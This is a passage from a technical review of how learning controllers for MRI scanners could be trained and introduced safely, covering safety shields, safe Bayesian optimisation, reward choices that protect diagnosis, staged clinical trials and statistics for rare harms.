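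Recent work tries to account for such errors explicitly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single best-fitting model with a set of models consistent with the data, and permits only policies that are safe enough under all of them. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence during both learning and later use, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulate. *ProSh* (2025) adjusts the probabilities of the controller's actions using a learned estimate of future cost. If that estimate is wrong by Δ, the cost can exceed its limit by γΔ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor; for example, the excess can be 0.99 when Δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

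Some shields are designed to allow a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent crossed a slippery grid with lava tiles. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 prevented most accidents and sped up learning, but a few violations still occurred. A one-in-a-thousand risk may be acceptable for a blurred add-on image, but not for a burn.

### A safe set around the standard flip angle

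Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from settings that people already know to be safe and expands outwards. It suits a scanner well, since every hospital has a standard protocol to start from. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every setting, including untried ones. A new setting a′ joins the safe set if, for every safety measure, some setting a already in the set satisfies

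μ(a) − kσ(a) − L × |a − a′| ≥ 0

The safety measure is positive when the setting is safe, k sets how cautious to be about the prediction, and L is the maximum rate at which the measure can change between settings. The program then tries the candidate with the most uncertain prediction, among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. If the assumptions hold, then with a chosen probability every setting tried in the entire search is safe, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average.

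An MRI example shows how the set grows. Take a scan with a pulse every 20 milliseconds, a very short echo time and a standard flip angle of 20°. If the scanner destroys the leftover sideways magnetisation before each pulse, each tissue's signal settles at

S = H × sin α × (1 − E) / (1 − E × cos α), where E = e^(−TR/T1)

H is the hydrogen content and α is the flip angle. The tissue and watery fluid from the earlier examples have T1 values of 1,300 and 3,000 milliseconds, and the tissue contains 62% as much hydrogen as the fluid. One unit of signal is a thousandth of the fluid's largest possible signal. At 20°, the tissue is 9.2 units brighter than the fluid. Suppose doctors need a difference of at least 6 units, each measurement is wrong by at most 0.5 units, and the controller doesn't know the formula. The interlock checks heating separately.

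1. At 20° the difference is certainly at least 8.7, which leaves 2.7 units to spare. With L set cautiously at 3 units per degree, every angle within 2.7/3 = 0.9° is safe.
2. The scanner tries 19.1° and measures 9.1. This leaves 2.6 units to spare, so the safe set extends down to 18.2°.
3. At 18.2° it measures 9.0, and the set extends to 17.4°.

The steps become shorter as the contrast falls, and the set stops growing near 13.5°.

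The rule can allow unsafe settings if L is too low. Near 20°, the contrast changes by only about 0.14 units per degree, so an engineer might consider an L of 0.5 generous. With that value, the first step would reach 14.6°, where the scanner would measure a contrast of 7.4 units. The rule would then also classify 12.8° as safe, although the true contrast there is 5.8 units, below the minimum.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a small four-rotor drone, where it tuned a flight controller over 30 trials without trying any unsafe setting. In a later task, a search without the safety constraints eventually selected an unsafe setting. For these flights they dropped L, relied on the Gaussian process alone and set k to 2.

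That shortcut is common, but it removes the guarantee. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) explain that the correct k depends on an upper bound for the function's norm, which is roughly a measure of how complicated the function is. They know of no way to get this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and their simulations show that a wrong bound can cause serious safety violations. Their alternative relies only on L and a limit on measurement error, as in the flip-angle example. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. For MRI contrast, the approach of Fiedler and colleagues is probably better, because a Bloch simulation can supply a cautious L. The limit on measurement error is more doubtful, because a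 sudden head movement could exceed it.

Learning across patients also requires a measure of how alike they are. Berkenkamp and colleagues add a "context", such as the drone's speed, and assume that similar contexts have similar safe settings. For a scanner, the context might be the body part and the patient's weight. If no setting is known to be safe in a new context, the algorithm stops and requests help from an expert. This sensible rule works only if the context includes the differences between patients that affect which settings are safe. Two patients of the same weight, having the same body part scanned, would have the same context even if only one had a metal implant.

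Noise can also push the search towards the edge of the permitted range. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated searches for the best electrical stimulation of a patient's brain. They gave each search the true safety boundary in advance and ran it for eight blocks of 150 trials. When the effect of stimulation was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, standard methods often missed the best setting, mainly because they spent too many trials at the boundaries. A method designed to avoid the boundaries worked for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations. On a scanner, the boundary may be where heating or force is highest, so extra trials there would increase patients' exposure and waste their time.

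### No worse than the standard protocol

A hospital could also let the controller learn freely from data but adopt a new policy only if it is very likely to match or beat the old one. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) states the rule for self-driving software:

use the candidate if ρ₋(candidate) > ρ(current policy); otherwise keep the current policy

ρ is the estimated average performance and ρ₋ is a lower confidence bound on it. Suppose the standard protocol has an average image quality of 0.70, and a candidate averages 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 25 scans, the candidate's 95% lower bound is 0.72 − 1.645 × 0.10/√25 = 0.69, so the hospital keeps the standard protocol. After 100 scans the bound is 0.704, and the candidate passes.

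Repeated testing weakens this protection. A candidate that is exactly as good as the standard has a 5% chance of passing a test. If a hospital tests 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and slightly worse candidates will sometimes pass too. The rule also compares each candidate with the current policy, so small mistakes could accumulate over many updates. Comparing every candidate with the original protocol would prevent this drift.

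Another method restricts the policy itself. In baseline bootstrapping, the new policy must copy the old one wherever the data are thin:

π(a | x) = π_b(a | x) whenever N(x, a) < N_min

π_b is the old policy, x describes the patient, and N(x, a) counts the past scans in which setting a was used in that situation. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the result falls short of the old policy by at most a small amount ζ, with probability 1 − δ. The caution is necessary. When *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) tested ordinary reinforcement learning that assumed the best about actions missing from the data, the results were awful.

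A less strict version allows small departures from the old policy where the data are uncertain. Its inventors called it provably safe, and two later papers repeated the claim. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that the proof does not hold, although the method had performed well in experiments. A hospital or regulator should therefore have someone check the proof itself rather than rely on citations.

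The new policy also needs to be compared with the standard protocol under the same conditions. Suppose the standard protocol scores 0.60 on a noisy scanner and 0.80 on a quiet one, while a new policy scores 0.65 and 0.85. A test that compares the new policy's worst score with the standard's best would reject the new policy, even though it is better on both scanners. The standard protocol would fail the same test. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) avoids this problem by comparing the two policies under matching conditions. An add-on scan makes this practical, since a hospital can scan the same patient with both settings, one after the other.

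All these guarantees concern average performance, so a policy could improve images for most patients but make them worse for those with rare anatomy. A hospital would need to run the comparison separately for such groups, which have the fewest scans.

### What the bounds exclude

In the flip-angle example, the search is safe, but the best angle it can reach, about 21.5°, improves the contrast by less than 1%. An angle of 3.5° would be much better. The two materials differ by about 14 units there, roughly 50% more than at the standard setting. The fluid is brighter than the tissue at 3.5° because the angle is too small for the tissue's faster recovery to matter much. The search can't cross to this setting because it must keep the contrast above 6 units, and the materials look equally bright at an angle in between, near 9.4°.

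The method's guarantee allows for this, since Berkenkamp and colleagues promise only that the search will find the best setting it can safely reach from its starting point. A more cautious program reaches fewer settings, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that an overly conservative bound can leave the search "getting stuck". Baseline bootstrapping has the same problem in an extreme form. If a hospital has always used 20°, it has no records of any other angle, so the new policy must copy the old one exactly.

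Engineers could find the 3.5° angle in a Bloch simulation, test it on volunteers, and then start a second search there. But the discovery would then come from the simulation, and live training would only refine it. Restricting the search limits learning most where the case for live training is strongest, when there are many settings to combine and no reliable formula for choosing them. Without a formula, L is hard to choose, and with many settings, each cautious step covers a far smaller share of the possible combinations.

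The bounds can instead move as evidence accumulates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data, but may have to explore actions the shield forbids, which trades safety for information. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) proceeds more cautiously, using one set of data to propose a larger safe region and a separate set to test it, and keeping the old region if the test fails. This prevents a lucky run of good scans from both suggesting an expansion and confirming it, but a hospital needs roughly twice as many scans. Even the newest methods need a safe starting point. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at every step of a search, but only from an initial set of safe settings.

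### Returning to the standard protocol

All of these methods need a fallback for when no safe options remain, and on a scanner the natural choice is the standard protocol. The controller should hand over to it when the shield finds no permitted action, when a measurement is missing or implausible, or when the patient is unlike anyone in the data. The scanner should store the fallback settings where the controller cannot change them, and check them for each patient before any exploration begins. The fallback should also remain the original protocol, because if it were replaced by the controller's latest policy, a bad update could damage both the controller and its fallback.

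Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, without considering what happens afterwards. Their shield simulates a few steps ahead and picks the safe action with the best predicted outcome. It worked well on small grids with a known model. During patient scans, a fixed fallback is probably the better choice despite its lower performance, because staff can test it in advance and know what the scanner will do.

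The handover to the standard protocol must leave enough time to complete it. If a patient has a 20-minute slot and the protocol takes 12 minutes, exploration has to end by the eighth minute, with enough of the heating allowance left for the remaining scans. In an add-on scan, the fallback is to stop and let the patient go. An ultrasound robot has to lift the probe before it stops, because if it freezes while pressing with 12 newtons, it keeps pressing.

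## Choosing a reward that protects the diagnosis

A scan can stay within every physical limit and still hide disease. Training pushes a controller towards whatever raises its reward, so the choice of reward affects whether it drifts towards such scans. Ideally, the reward would fall whenever an action made a real abnormality harder to find. Nobody can calculate this effect while the patient is in the scanner, so designers have to use a substitute.

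| Reward | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference image | Seconds after both scans | Small lesions; any improvement on the reference |
| Contrast between chosen tissues | Seconds after each image | Disease that barely affects those tissues' overall brightness |
| Confidence of a disease classifier | Usually under a second | Diseases outside its training; its own mistakes |
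| Radiologists' ratings | Hours or days | Lesions missing from an image that looks good |
| Later diagnosis | Weeks or months, if ever | Disease in patients who have no further tests |

### Image similarity and contrast

Many controllers that choose k-space lines earn reward for bringing the image closer to a complete one. Lu and colleagues, for example, rewarded the improvement after each line in

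Q = λ₁ × SSIM + λ₂ × (1 − NMSE)

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. NMSE is the normalised mean squared error, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Scores like these average over the whole image, so a small lesion hardly affects them. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated the effect on another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. If a lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and erasing it makes the error there r times the error elsewhere, the score falls by

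10 × log₁₀(1 + f × (r − 1)) decibels

An infarct (an area of tissue killed by a stroke) with a volume of 100 cubic millimetres is nearly 6 millimetres across. Its share of a 1.4-litre brain, f, is about 0.00007. With r at 100, the loss is 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in squared error. A controller could therefore erase the infarct and still gain reward by reducing squared error in the rest of the image by 1%.

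The calculation does not show how often lesions vanish in practice, and there is little published evidence on this. Only 18 of the 263 studies in the review recorded both an image score and radiologists' assessments of the same data. None of the 18 reported how closely the score's ranking of the images matched the radiologists' ranking.

Live training also makes it hard to find a reference image. In an add-on scan, the clinical image could serve, but the controller would then earn the most reward for copying the existing protocol. In the earlier example, the image taken at a 3.5° flip angle would score badly against a reference taken at 20° because it reverses which material is brighter, even though it separates the two materials better.

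Contrast measures, such as the dip test in MR-double-zero, need no reference image. But a 100-cubic-millimetre lesion makes up only 1/14,000 of the brain, so it barely changes the brightness histogram. If a white-matter lesion is as bright as grey matter, its voxels fall in the grey-matter peak and the score stays high.

### Missing and invented details

Learned reconstruction methods have removed real structures and added false ones. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that every entry in the 2019 contest began to miss abnormalities when the scan kept only an eighth of the data. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* reports that many of the best-performing models in the 2020 contest produced false but realistic features that SSIM did not detect. Some of these errors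 made abnormal structures look normal.

The problem also affects X-ray images. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a CT image in which a neural network split one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a structure resembling plaque. Both errors looked plausible until the researchers compared the image with the original.

These errors arise because a shortened scan leaves part of k-space unmeasured, and the reconstruction has to fill the gap from what it learned in training. Let x be the true image without some detail d, F the Fourier transform, and M the grid of measured lines. If d affects only the unmeasured lines, then

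M ⊙ F(x + d) = M ⊙ F(x)

The scanner records the same data with or without the detail, so checking the reconstruction against those data cannot reveal the error. A detail that leaves a faint trace in the data can also disappear from the reconstruction. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes adding blood vessels to one brain image and removing some from another. In both cases, the network treated the change in the data as noise and produced an image resembling the unaltered one. A controller that chooses which lines to measure also determines what the reconstruction has to fill in, so a poor reward can make such errors more likely.

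An average can hide a possible miss, as a small clinical comparison described by Mai and colleagues shows. Two blinded neuroradiologists read 66 pairs of brain examinations, each pair consisting of a 2-minute and a 10-minute protocol. The main diagnosis matched in 65 pairs, and overall diagnostic quality did not differ significantly. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent infarct was less conspicuous on the fast scan, which had thicker slices. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a reward based on average quality would have scored the two protocols about equally.

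### The price of scan time

For their experiment on a volunteer, Zaiss and colleagues combined image error and scan time in one score:

loss = 1 − q·s

- q = (0.195 − error) / 0.195, where 0.195 is the error of the starting scan
- s = (86 − t) / 86, where t is the new scan's duration in seconds and 86 is the reference scan's

The loss is 1 − q·s, and lower is better, so a learning controller could use q·s as its reward. The winning scan took 37 seconds and had an error of 0.119. Its q was 0.076/0.195 = 0.39 and its s was 49/86 = 0.57, which gives a loss of 1 − 0.39 × 0.57 = 0.78.

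A scan of about 44 seconds with an error of 0.107 would have a q of 0.45, an s of 0.49 and the same loss of 0.78. Seven seconds of scanning therefore offset 0.012 of error in the formula. This trade-off comes from multiplying q by s, not from a clinician's judgement of how much error a diagnosis can tolerate. The shorter scan might be better for a restless child, and the more accurate one for someone with a faint lesion. Repeating the reference scan gave an error of 0.1 to 0.116, so head movement could easily decide which of the two scans scored better.

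The formula gives odd results at the extremes. A perfect image that took the full 86 seconds would have a loss of 1, the same as the starting scan. If a scan is worse than the starting scan, q is negative, and making the scan longer lowers its loss. The group's worst attempt had an error of 0.237 in 33 seconds and a loss of 1.13, but with the same error in 60 seconds, its loss would have been 1.07. This hardly matters for ranking finished sequences, but a controller that produced bad images early in training would earn more reward by taking longer to produce them.

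Zaiss and colleagues chose mean absolute error for the score because mean squared error had rewarded blur, which the agents could produce by filtering heavily or lowering the resolution. Suppose four pixels across an edge should have the values 0, 0, 1, 1. A sharp edge one pixel out of place gives 0, 1, 1, 1, and a blurred edge gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Both have a total absolute error of 1, but the total squared error is 1 for the sharp edge and only 0.5 for the blurred one.

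The group later re-ranked the images from one of its simulated contests with five other metrics. Squared error, its square root and SSIM gave nearly the same order as absolute error, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.40 when geometric distortion was corrected in software before the error was measured. It was only 0.12 for DISTS, which compares features extracted by a neural network and placed many of the tuned sequences below the original code. All six metrics ranked the same two images best. A controller in training would produce mostly imperfect images, which are the ones the metrics ranked differently.

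### A classifier that sets the reward and ends the scan

A classifier can score the diagnosis more directly. Puglisi and colleagues measured the classifier's error as −ln(probability given to the correct answer) and rewarded each new line by how much it lowered that error. If a knee has torn cartilage and the classifier's probability of a tear rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is −1.39.

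The correct diagnosis is known for stored scans but not for a patient still in the scanner, so a designer might reward the classifier's confidence instead, defined as the larger of its probabilities for "tear" and "no tear". If the patient has a tear but the classifier's probability of one falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the controller would earn reward for making the classifier more certain of a wrong answer.

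Even with correct answers, the reward can fail without an obvious error message. *Frequency-Hierarchical Active k-Space Sampling for Diagnostic MRI* (2026) reports that in early experiments the classifier and the policy scaled their data differently, which "quietly broke the reward signal" partway through scans.

In some designs, the classifier controls more than the reward. *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to detect a knee problem and another to grade its severity. These networks supply both the reward and the policy's input features, and the scan can end when they are confident enough. If the detection network finds no disease in a patient during training, the program drops the severity reward for that patient. The network is most likely to miss subtle disease, so patients who have it contribute least to learning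 how to grade severity.

Ending the scan based on the classifier's output adds another danger. With the 95% threshold that Puglisi and colleagues tested, a slice without a cartilage tear needed only about ten lines on average. If one of those knees also contained an unexpected bone tumour, the classifier would have no output for it, and an image made from so few lines would probably not be good enough for a radiologist to see the tumour.

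A high confidence threshold also gives little protection when a condition is rare. If only 2% of knee slices showed a certain abnormality, a perfectly calibrated classifier could be 98% confident that a slice was free of it before measuring anything. Puglisi and colleagues required at least two lines, but a hospital would need a far larger minimum.

The classifier's mistakes can then enter its next round of training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tear, and the classifier misses 20 of them and ends their scans early. If the hospital records those 20 knees as healthy, the next training set will have 80 knees labelled as torn and 920 labelled as healthy, including the 20 mislabelled ones. Retraining on these labels would make the classifier more confident that knees with similar tears are healthy. It would then end similar patients' scans even earlier, leaving less data in which anyone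 could notice the problem.

### Early stopping with a statistical guarantee

Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025), in *CUTE-MRI*, proposed stopping a scan when the uncertainty in a clinical measurement becomes small enough. They replayed stored scans to measure the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap and the heart's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The program started with one thirty-second of the data and added more in stages, up to a quarter. At each stage:

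1. A neural network generated 20 plausible images from the data so far.
2. Another network outlined the anatomy in each image, and the program calculated the measurement from the outlines.
3. The program calculated the measurements' mean, w, and standard deviation, σ.
4. It formed the interval w ± kσ and stopped if the interval was narrower than 0.5 cubic centimetres for cartilage or 15 percentage points for ejection fraction.

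The factor k comes from conformal prediction, a method that calibrates uncertainty on people whose true values are known. For each of n such people, the program divides the error by σ. It then sorts the results from smallest to largest and sets k to the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If new patients are statistically interchangeable with the calibration group, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

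| | Knee, uncalibrated | Knee, calibrated | Heart, uncalibrated | Heart, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration at stopping | 32 | 4.35 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Average error | 0.91 cm³ | 0.42 cm³ | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Intervals containing the true value | 17.6% | 61.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

Calibration greatly reduced the errors, but neither measurement reached the promised 90%. The knee scans were also only slightly faster than scans at a fixed fourfold acceleration, the slowest option.

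Fischer and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test groups differed. The groups were also very small, with ten calibration subjects for the knee and five for the heart. With five subjects, the formula requires the sixth-smallest result, which does not exist, and even the largest can guarantee only 5/6, or 83%. The stopping rule is probably another cause. The researchers calibrated each stage separately, so the guarantee applies to a stage chosen in advance, but the program stops at the first narrow interval. This favours stages at which σ happens to be too small.

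A valid 90% guarantee would still be an average over patients, so the intervals could be wrong for almost everyone with a rare anatomy. It would also cover only the chosen measurement, which a tumour near the cartilage might not affect. Mai and colleagues add that uncertainty can be low where a reconstruction has removed a lesion, because all the plausible images may lack it. In live training, each policy update could change the pattern of errors, and the hospital would have to recalibrate.

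### Radiologists' ratings and later diagnoses

Radiologists can recognise problems that an image score misses, but their quality ratings do not always match how well they can find disease. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced radiologists to read scans from 120 patients. They read either the original images or images that a neural network had reconstructed from a third or a sixth of the data.

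The detection score was the probability that a reader was more suspicious of a patient with significant cancer than of one without. It fell from 0.86 on the original scans to 0.82 on faster scans and 0.80 on the fastest, though the decline was not statistically significant. The average rating of overall quality rose from 2.74 to 2.81 out of 4. A controller rewarded with these ratings would not have been penalized for scanning faster.

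The effect of learned reconstruction on diagnosis can depend on who reads the images. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, it raised radiology residents' detection score for stroke from 0.844 to 0.888 but lowered neuroradiologists' from 0.911 to 0.857. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, all three readers, experienced and inexperienced alike, had higher overall detection scores and fewer false positives with the newer of two learned methods. But one of them found slightly fewer of the actual lesions, so a detection score can rise even when a reader misses more disease.

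If radiologists do supply the reward, they should compare two images of the same patient rather than score each one. In one experiment cited by Mai and colleagues, radiologists agreed 70.4% of the time when ranking images but only 25% when scoring them on a scale.

A reward based on a later diagnosis is closer to the truth but slow to arrive. In the prostate study, the median wait between scan and biopsy was 1.4 months. A scanner that examined ten such patients each working day would examine about 300 more before a typical biopsy result came back, perhaps under several newer versions of the policy.

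Many patients never get a diagnosis that is independent of the MRI. The study counted 95 patients as free of significant cancer, 71 of them because the original MRI had looked normal or nearly so. If a controller produced images that hid a tumour, the patient might have no biopsy, and the scan would be recorded as a success. Later diagnoses are therefore better suited to checking a policy than to training it, and hospitals should also follow up some patients with normal scans.

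### Safeguards against a bad reward

The simplest protection is a minimum set of complete images that the controller cannot shorten or change. Radiologists would choose a set that covers the whole region, so that it could also show diseases nobody had asked about. An add-on scan meets this condition because the clinical images already exist. The risk returns when a hospital uses the learned policy for the clinical scan itself, so the minimum set has to stay in place.

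If the controller may shorten scans outside that set, the hospital could still complete a random one in ten of those it wanted to stop. Each abnormality that the shortened scan would have missed would represent about ten among all the scans the controller wanted to stop. The complete images would also provide training data that the classifier had not selected.

Several metrics protect the diagnosis better than one, provided that a gain in one cannot cancel a loss in another. For example, a hospital could reject any policy that worsened any one metric by more than a set amount. The tests should include realistic disturbances, since *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a small amount of noise can reverse a ranking of methods on ideal data. sFRC, a method from Kc and colleagues, compares small patches of an image with the same patches of a reference and flags poor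 matches. It can find a local error that an average hides, but it needs a complete reference image and an expert to check the flagged patches.

Radiologists should then look for disease without knowing which policy produced each image. Van Lohuizen and colleagues spaced their reading sessions four weeks apart so that radiologists would be less likely to remember a case. The choice of images also matters. In the 2020 fastMRI contest, the organizers chose the three finalists in each track by SSIM, so a method that preserved disease but had a lower SSIM score would not have reached the radiologists.

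Finding no significant difference is not enough to approve a policy, because a small study can easily overlook a real loss. In a non-inferiority test, clinicians decide beforehand on the largest acceptable loss, m, and the new policy passes only if

upper confidence limit of (standard detection score − new detection score) < m

For the fastest prostate scans, the paired estimate of the loss was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.12), smaller than the gap between the two averages. If m were 0.05, the fast scan would fail because the true loss could be as large as 0.12. The interval is wide partly because the study included only 25 patients with significant cancer.

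Testing a policy on a rare disease takes far more patients. To show with 95% confidence that the policy misses fewer than 5% of cases, a hospital would need 59 cases with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one patient in 200 has the disease, the hospital would have to scan about 11,800 patients to find 59 cases.

A test set that deliberately includes rare cases is more practical, but public data have serious gaps. Mai and colleagues found no study that used a dataset curated for acute stroke or brain haemorrhage. The expert labels for fastMRI cover 30 kinds of brain abnormality, but not haemorrhage. Hospitals could fill some of these gaps by saving complete k-space from patients with known disease. To test a policy that changes the flip angle or timing, they would have to scan such patients with both the old and new settings.

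## Staged trials, monitoring and the operator's role

A policy that does well on stored scans and phantoms can still fail on patients, so a hospital would need to introduce it in stages, with few people at risk in the early ones. There is no known standard for doing this with a scanner that learns. The order below combines practices from medical software, self-driving cars and health apps, and its thresholds are suggestions.

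| Stage | What to measure | What permits the next stage | What stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | Settings the controller would have chosen, their predicted SAR, response times, missing data | 300 examinations in a row with no request beyond a limit; a log that reproduces every choice | Any command from the controller reaching the scanner |
| 2. Healthy volunteers | Measured power, comfort, image quality against the simulator's prediction | Interlock and fallback work in every deliberate test; images match predictions | An injury, or a setting beyond a limit that passes the interlock |
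| 3. Add-on scans, frozen policy | Image quality against the standard protocol, discomfort, scans that end early | Blinded readers find no unacceptable loss; patients tolerate the scans | An injury, a delay to anyone's care, or repeated failures in one group of patients |
| 4. Add-on scans, updated policy | The same, for each version, always against the original protocol | Several versions in a row pass the tests from stage 3 | A version that does worse than the standard, or an update that the log cannot reproduce |
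| 5. Diagnostic part of the examination | Missed disease, repeat scans, injuries reported later | No further stage; monitoring continues | A missed finding that staff trace to the controller, or any stop condition from stages 2 to 4 |

This order delays combining new settings with a changing policy for as long as possible. Live training begins only in stage 4. In stage 3 the policy is frozen, but it can still explore by choosing at random, with fixed probabilities, among settings that experts have checked. If the scanner records those probabilities, engineers can later use the data to estimate how other policies would have performed, which ordinary hospital archives rarely allow.

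### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the controller receives data from routine examinations and makes its choices, but the scanner follows the standard protocol. On an MRI scanner, each cycle would run as follows:

1. The scanner makes a measurement with the protocol's settings.
2. It sends a copy to the controller over a connection that carries nothing back.
3. The controller chooses the next settings. A log records the choice, the data behind it, the policy version and the response time.
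4. A separate program calculates the SAR of the chosen settings and whether the interlock would have blocked them.
5. The scanner ignores the choice and continues with the protocol.

Tesla was an early user of the method in cars. According to Green Car Reports, Sterling Anderson, who ran its Autopilot programme, told a conference in 2016 that the company was testing new features through updates to customers' cars. The test software made decisions without steering the car. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla quietly updates software to test new Autopilot features* notes that this is safe only if the company has properly isolated the test software from the active software. The same condition applies to a scanner, which is why the connection is one-way.

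Medical researchers call a similar procedure a silent trial. According to *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running such trials in pathology, a recent review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Silent trials can reveal faults that tests on stored data miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for using prediction models with live medical records, gives the examples of broken data connections and training groups that researchers selected using information that becomes available only after the prediction. A scanner controller could have the second fault if its training data included a diagnosis that staff enter after the scan.

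Silent trials work well for software that makes predictions, because the true answer often turns up later whatever the software predicted. But a controller's choices change the data. If the protocol uses a flip angle of 20° and the controller would have chosen 25°, the scanner measures only the image at 20°, so nobody can score the image at 25°. The exception is a controller that only chooses lines of k-space, because engineers can replay its choices on a complete scan.

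Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose a controller wrongly raises the flip angle by 10% at each of ten steps. If it were running the scan, the angle would grow from 20° to 52°, and with the other settings unchanged the SAR would be 6.7 times as high. In shadow mode each step starts again from 20°, so the log shows ten errors of 2°.

Car developers have the same problem. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that tests without feedback do not account for compounding errors. In *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Wang (2021) ran a virtual car alongside a real one, using the real car's sensor data. Once the two cars' positions differ, those data no longer show what the virtual car would see. Wang corrected the data for the difference in position and ran each virtual car for only a limited time. There is no equally simple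 correction for an MRI scan at a different flip angle. A Bloch simulation could estimate the missing image, but the result would again depend on the simulator.

### From volunteers to the diagnostic scan

Scanning volunteers provides images that shadow mode cannot. Staff can compare the measured contrast with the simulator's prediction and ask the volunteers about warmth, tingling and noise. They should also provoke failures, for example by disconnecting the controller or sending it incomplete data, to check that the scanner returns to the standard protocol. To test whether the interlock blocks requests that exceed a limit, staff should use a phantom instead of a volunteer, because the interlock may fail.

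In stage 3, the controller's add-on scans should be compared with other add-on scans, because patients are more likely to move or ask to stop after half an hour in the scanner. A hospital could randomly assign half the patients to an add-on scan with the standard settings. *DEPLOYR* similarly includes randomisation, because the accuracy of a model's predictions does not measure what happens to patients when staff start to use it.

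Staff should set the stopping rule before the trial starts. Suppose 2% of patients normally ask to end an add-on scan early. If the controller made no difference, the chance that six or more of its first 100 patients would ask to stop early is about 1.5%, so six would be a reasonable threshold for pausing the trial. A single serious burn should stop the trial immediately.

The hospital could begin stage 5 with one body part, one clinical question and a frozen version that has passed stage 4, while keeping the minimum set of complete images. Each stage that involves people would need ethical review and may also need a regulator's permission.

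Live use can still reveal ordinary problems that earlier tests missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a program that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya. For clinicians in the comparison group, the program ran in shadow mode, which recorded when they would have received an alert. When staff watched clinicians use the program, they found that slow computer systems were delaying its feedback, which had not come up in testing before the launch. A controller that has 2 milliseconds to respond should therefore run in shadow mode on the hospital's own equipment at its busiest times.

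### How many examinations show that harm is rare

Suppose each examination has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n examinations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is 3/n. The 300 clean examinations in stage 1 would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the controller requests forbidden settings in fewer than 1% of examinations. That is enough to move on to volunteers protected by an interlock, but far too weak for patients without one.

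To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 examinations, a hospital needs about 300,000 examinations without harm. A scanner that handles 6,000 a year would take 50 years. A single injury during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 examinations, or 79 years. If staff learned of only half the injuries, the hospital would need about 600,000 examinations with no reported injury. Staff may miss MRI burns because patients might not notice them until they are home, so the trial should include a follow-up call.

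A hundred scanners could finish in six months, but only if they ran the same policy on similar patients. Examinations are also not fully independent, because one scanner may see the same kinds of patient every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubt about independence can eventually undermine confidence even when no failures occur. In an extreme case, 300,000 successful knee scans would provide almost no evidence of how the controller behaves with pregnant patients.

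Evidence from outside the trial can reduce the number. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from nuclear safety that researchers have adapted to self-driving cars, combines it with the examinations while assuming the worst about whatever remains unknown. Suppose engineers have good grounds for 90% confidence that harm is no more common than 1 in 1,000,000. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate just above 1 in 100,000, so the method gives it the remaining 10%. After n examinations without harm, the confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 is

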